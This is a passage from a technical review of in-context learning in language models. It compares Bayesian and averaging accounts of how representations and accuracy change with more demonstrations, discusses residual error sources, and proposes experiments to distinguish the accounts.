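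They fitted averages over 100 random prompts, and individual prompts may behave differently. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) proposes that in-context learning can involve sudden shifts from one discrete hypothesis to another. Averaging would hide such shifts, as it hid the jumps in Schoch and Ji's accuracy curves.

### Whether the curves reveal inference

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian formula with three that assume nothing about inference. Their formula for the probability of the next correct answer is

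$$p(n) = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

Here $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the prior probabilities of the right and wrong tasks, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of the correct answer under each task, and $K$ measures how much the model learns from one demonstration. Setting $K=1$ and using the earlier numbers gives the last column of the first table.

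They fitted all four formulas to small models trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text and to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. For the artificial text, they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the rest. The errors below are relative to the average probability.

| Formula | Prediction error, artificial text | Fitting error, real models |
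|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic in log n | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian formula extrapolated best when the data came from a few distinct tasks. On real models the differences were tiny, and the logistic formula did slightly better. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference but don't prove that language models perform it.

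In the grid task, the shape of a curve is weak evidence about the mechanism that produced it. The cautious copier described earlier, which only counts which word has followed which, gives valid neighbours a total probability of $l/(l+112)$ after $l$ tokens. Its log odds are $\log l - \log 112$, which fits the logistic formula exactly. The belief formula also approximates this curve arbitrarily well as $\alpha$ approaches 1. A model could therefore fit both formulas very well without using any hypothesis about the graph.

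Kowalyshyn and colleagues used the belief formula in their experiment with two competing graphs. They made the prior depend on complexity, $b_k = b_0 - \lambda C_k$, where $C_k$ is the number of bits needed to list the graph's edges (96 for the grid and 64 for the ring). They found a positive $\lambda$ and took it as a sign that the model penalises complex structures. But a straight line passes through any two points, so with two graphs a positive $\lambda$ means only that the fitted prior was lower for the grid. Testing the relationship between complexity and the prior would require graphs with several different numbers of edges.

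### Averaging over the context

The average of $k$ independent measurements typically misses the true value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Attention heads compute weighted averages, so hidden states may converge for the same reason. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for random walks over a graph of words. They call the result double convergence because the hidden states converge both along the context and across layers.

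For convergence along the context, let $u_k$ be the hidden state at position $k$ and $x_k$ the word there. Each word $x$ has a limit $z_x$ that depends on the word and not on the position, and

$$\lVert u_k - z_{x_k} \rVert \le \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The allowed distance at position 1,600 is a quarter of that at position 100, so different occurrences of "apple" become more alike. Suppose "apple" attends to a set of words, such as its neighbours, in proportion to how often each has appeared. If the hidden states entering the layer satisfy a bound of this form, the hidden states leaving it do too, with a larger $\gamma$ that also contains the logarithm of the walk's length. The new limit for "apple" is the average of the old limits of the words it attends to, weighted by their frequency.

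To show convergence across layers, the theorem assumes that attention is a mixture of attention to the same word, to its neighbours, to all words equally, and to the first token. Mixing each word with its neighbours smooths the arrangement. For example, if each layer on a ring of eight words gives half of the weight to the word itself and a quarter to each neighbour, it multiplies the height of a pattern with $j$ waves around the ring by $\tfrac12(1+\cos(2\pi j/8))$.

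| Waves around the ring | Height kept after 1 layer | Height kept after 5 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.0001 |
| 4 (alternating words) | 0 | 0 |

Soon almost only the single wave remains, and plotting it produces the ring. Yang and colleagues prove that rough patterns shrink to zero relative to smooth ones as the context length, and then the number of layers, goes to infinity.

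This explains several observations by Park and colleagues. Dirichlet energy falls without reaching zero because rough patterns shrink while smooth ones persist. Yang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, total energy fell from layer to layer while energy in the two smoothest patterns rose. The weighting by frequency also explains why the plotted grid is cramped at its edges, since the model in effect averages over a graph in which frequently visited words have stronger links.

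The theorem's most serious simplification is taking the attention patterns as given. In a real model they depend on the hidden states, so the theorem shows what happens once attention follows the graph but doesn't explain how attention comes to follow it. Yang and colleagues report that their four kinds of attention connection account for more than 70% of those in real models. The main version of the theorem also has one attention head per layer, leaves out the step that adds each layer's output to its input, and requires that the feed-forward blocks don't amplify rough patterns too much.

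The assumption that attention is proportional to frequency excludes the previous-token heads that Arditi found essential for the map. Such a head puts nearly all its attention on the preceding word, so its output keeps changing with that word however long the walk becomes. The average over many occurrences can still settle, but the theorem's bound applies to single hidden states.

Yang and colleagues also tested a prediction by replacing 1% of the steps in a walk with jumps to random words, which adds only rough patterns. With enough context, the model's continuations contained no invalid steps. This fits the theorem, but counting which words follow which would give the same result, because any particular wrong word follows "apple" far less often than the real neighbours of "apple" do.

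### A worked comparison of rates

In the definition task, one minus the RSA score between a prompt and the 120-demonstration reference fell from 0.200 with one demonstration to 0.030 with 24. Every curve in the next table starts at 0.200.

| Assumed decline of the gap | 1 demonstration | 8 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 0.200 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| $1/N$ | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
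| $1/N^{0.6}$ | 0.200 | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 8% per demonstration | 0.200 | 0.112 | 0.030 | 0.004 |

The measured gap of 0.030 is closer to the 0.041 expected from a $1/\sqrt{N}$ decline than to the 0.008 expected from a $1/N$ decline. This comparison illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it, because two points can't determine a curve. The curves in the last two rows both pass through the two points, although one is a power law and the other is an exponential, which task inference might produce. The reference also comes from a finite set of demonstrations and has its own random variation, so the gap may not approach zero as any of these formulas assumes.

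The theorem also bounds a different quantity, the distance between a hidden state and its limit, whereas RSA correlates two tables of similarities. Small random errors lower a correlation roughly in proportion to their squared size, so distances that shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$ would tend to make the RSA gap shrink as $1/N$. By that reasoning, the measured gap closes more slowly than simple averaging predicts. In addition, the theorem's main version covers walks, not the separate pairs of the definition task.

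### Errors that remain

A model can't name an object whose name it never learned, however clear the task is. Ambiguous descriptions also limit accuracy. A description of a small, sweet, orange-skinned citrus fruit could fit "mandarin", "tangerine" or "clementine". If the three are equally likely and only one counts as correct, the best possible accuracy on that query is one in three. If 12% of the queries were like this and the model got all the others right, its accuracy would be at most 92%.

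Xie and colleagues show that when tasks are too alike for demonstrations to distinguish, some error can remain even after infinitely many demonstrations, but the bound on it shrinks roughly as $1/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of tokens in each demonstration. Going from three tokens to nine would cut the bound to a quarter. Longer demonstrations can therefore reduce error that would remain however many short ones were added.

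A model may also know the facts but be poor at combining them. Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, used prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the model has to get from Oshawa to Canada and then to Ottawa. In Gemma-2-27B, a pair of attention heads in layer 24 carried information about which country it was. When the researchers copied in these heads' output from a prompt about another country, that country's capital moved into the model's ten most probable answers at least 73% of the time in one version of the test. With more demonstrations, up to the 20 tested, accuracy increased, as did the separation between countries in the model's representations and the causal effect of such heads. The 2-billion-parameter version had a much weaker form of the circuit and much lower accuracy. Adding demonstrations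 may not be enough to overcome that weakness, though a test with 20 demonstrations can't rule it out.

#### Too little information in the prompt

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, calculate exactly how much error missing information causes in a simple case. A one-layer model sees $L$ demonstrations of the form $y = w \cdot x$ and has to estimate the $D$ numbers in $w$. It then refines its estimate in repeated steps, which stand in for written reasoning. Let $\alpha = L/D$ (unrelated to the exponent in the belief formula), let $\tau$ be the number of training tasks divided by $D$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the noise in training. When $\alpha < 1$ and $\tau$ is large enough for the refinement to be stable, the error after unlimited steps is

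$$\mathcal{E}_\infty = \frac{(1-\alpha)(\tau-1)}{\tau-2-\sigma^2}$$

Estimating zero for every number gives an error of 1. With unlimited training tasks, the formula becomes $1-\alpha$. For example, 30 demonstrations can determine at most 30 of 50 unknowns, so 40% of the error remains. With 500 training tasks and a noise of 0.01, 45% remains.

Takanami and Pehlevan call this the saturation regime. Further reasoning can't remove the floor while the prompt stays the same, but in this setting enough demonstrations would, because each gives information about a new direction of $w$. Demonstrations can't remove a floor only when new ones give no information about what is missing, as with the missing links in the grid-rule task of Matsutani and colleagues.

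According to the theory, additional demonstrations can even do harm. The refinement is stable only above a threshold number of training tasks. For 50 unknowns and the same noise, the formula puts this threshold at about 330 tasks with 30 demonstrations, 630 with 50 and 170 with 100. With 30 demonstrations, a model trained on 500 tasks would therefore settle at a 45% error. With 50, its error would grow with every further step of long reasoning, and with 100 it would approach zero. These results apply to linear regression, and one step of the derivation has not been rigorously proved. Small models with ordinary attention showed the same kinds of behaviour, although their errors fell more gradually.

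#### Falling efficiency in long prompts

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured how many more demonstrations a model needs than the best possible Bayesian predictor to reach the same accuracy. They trained small transformers to predict points on wavy curves of unknown complexity, using prompts of up to 50 demonstrations, and tested them on prompts of up to 100. The transformers needed at most 10% more demonstrations than the Bayesian predictor for easy accuracy targets, which took about 19 demonstrations on average, and about 45% more for the hardest targets.

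Joo and Klabjan divide the model's error into three parts. The first comes from noise in the answers and cannot be reduced. The second comes from the ideal learner's remaining uncertainty, which shrinks with every demonstration. The third is the model's excess error over the ideal learner, which stopped shrinking after a few demonstrations. For example, if the ideal learner's error above the noise were $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ demonstrations and the model's excess were always 0.01, the model's error above the noise would level off near 0.01.

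| Target error above the noise | Ideal learner needs | Model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25 | 28 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 123 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 625 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | never reaches it |

A small constant shortfall makes little difference at first but eventually dominates the error. Joo and Klabjan prove a general version of this and call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning. But they assume that the excess error stays above some fixed value, which is most of what they need to reach their conclusion. Their evidence for this assumption comes from small models trained only on this task. Larger models and longer training prompts reduced the excess without changing the shape of its curve.

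They also found that the excess grew sharply once prompts became much longer than those used in training. This is one of the few results here that would explain a decline in accuracy, since in the inference and averaging formulas more correct demonstrations can only help. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened a language model's prompt with good material, performance first improved and then fell below that of a prompt with no demonstrations.

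### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

These accounts are compatible. A model could infer the task quickly, keep averaging for longer, and still stop short of perfect accuracy because some queries are ambiguous. Different experiments could isolate each effect.

Researchers could test these accounts on single prompts instead of averages. They would give the model the same queries after two independent demonstration sets of equal size, measure the distance between the two representations of each concept, and repeat this for many pairs of sets. If averaging is responsible, the distances should form one group that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, halving between 6 and 24 demonstrations. If the model switches between discrete tasks, the distances should form two groups near the tipping point, depending on whether both prompts have made the switch, and should fall much faster past that point.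 This comparison also doesn't need a 120-demonstration reference.

Changing the prior would also distinguish the two accounts. If the model is inferring the task, an instruction that names the task should act like extra demonstrations. In the worked example, the model would need about four fewer demonstrations if the prior odds rose from 1:100 to 1:1. The averaging account gives no reason to expect an instruction to reduce the variation between random sets of demonstrations.

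Researchers could test for a floor by keeping the demonstrations fixed and changing the query. If ambiguity causes the plateau, a second, more specific description of the citrus fruit should raise it. If the model hasn't identified the task, a better description should help less than more demonstrations would. If the model hasn't learned the fruit's name, neither should help.

The most direct test of the belief formula would be to measure the log odds between two tasks. When the demonstrations pair countries with their capitals and the query is "Germany", the formula predicts that the log odds of "Berlin" over "German" will keep growing as $N^{1-\alpha}$ long after every answer is correct. If the hidden states have converged, the log odds should level off too. Hong and colleagues' prompts would allow a fuller test, because their study already measured accuracy, the separation of concepts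 and the causal effect of particular heads on the same task. Extending those curves well beyond 20 demonstrations would show which of the three stops rising first.
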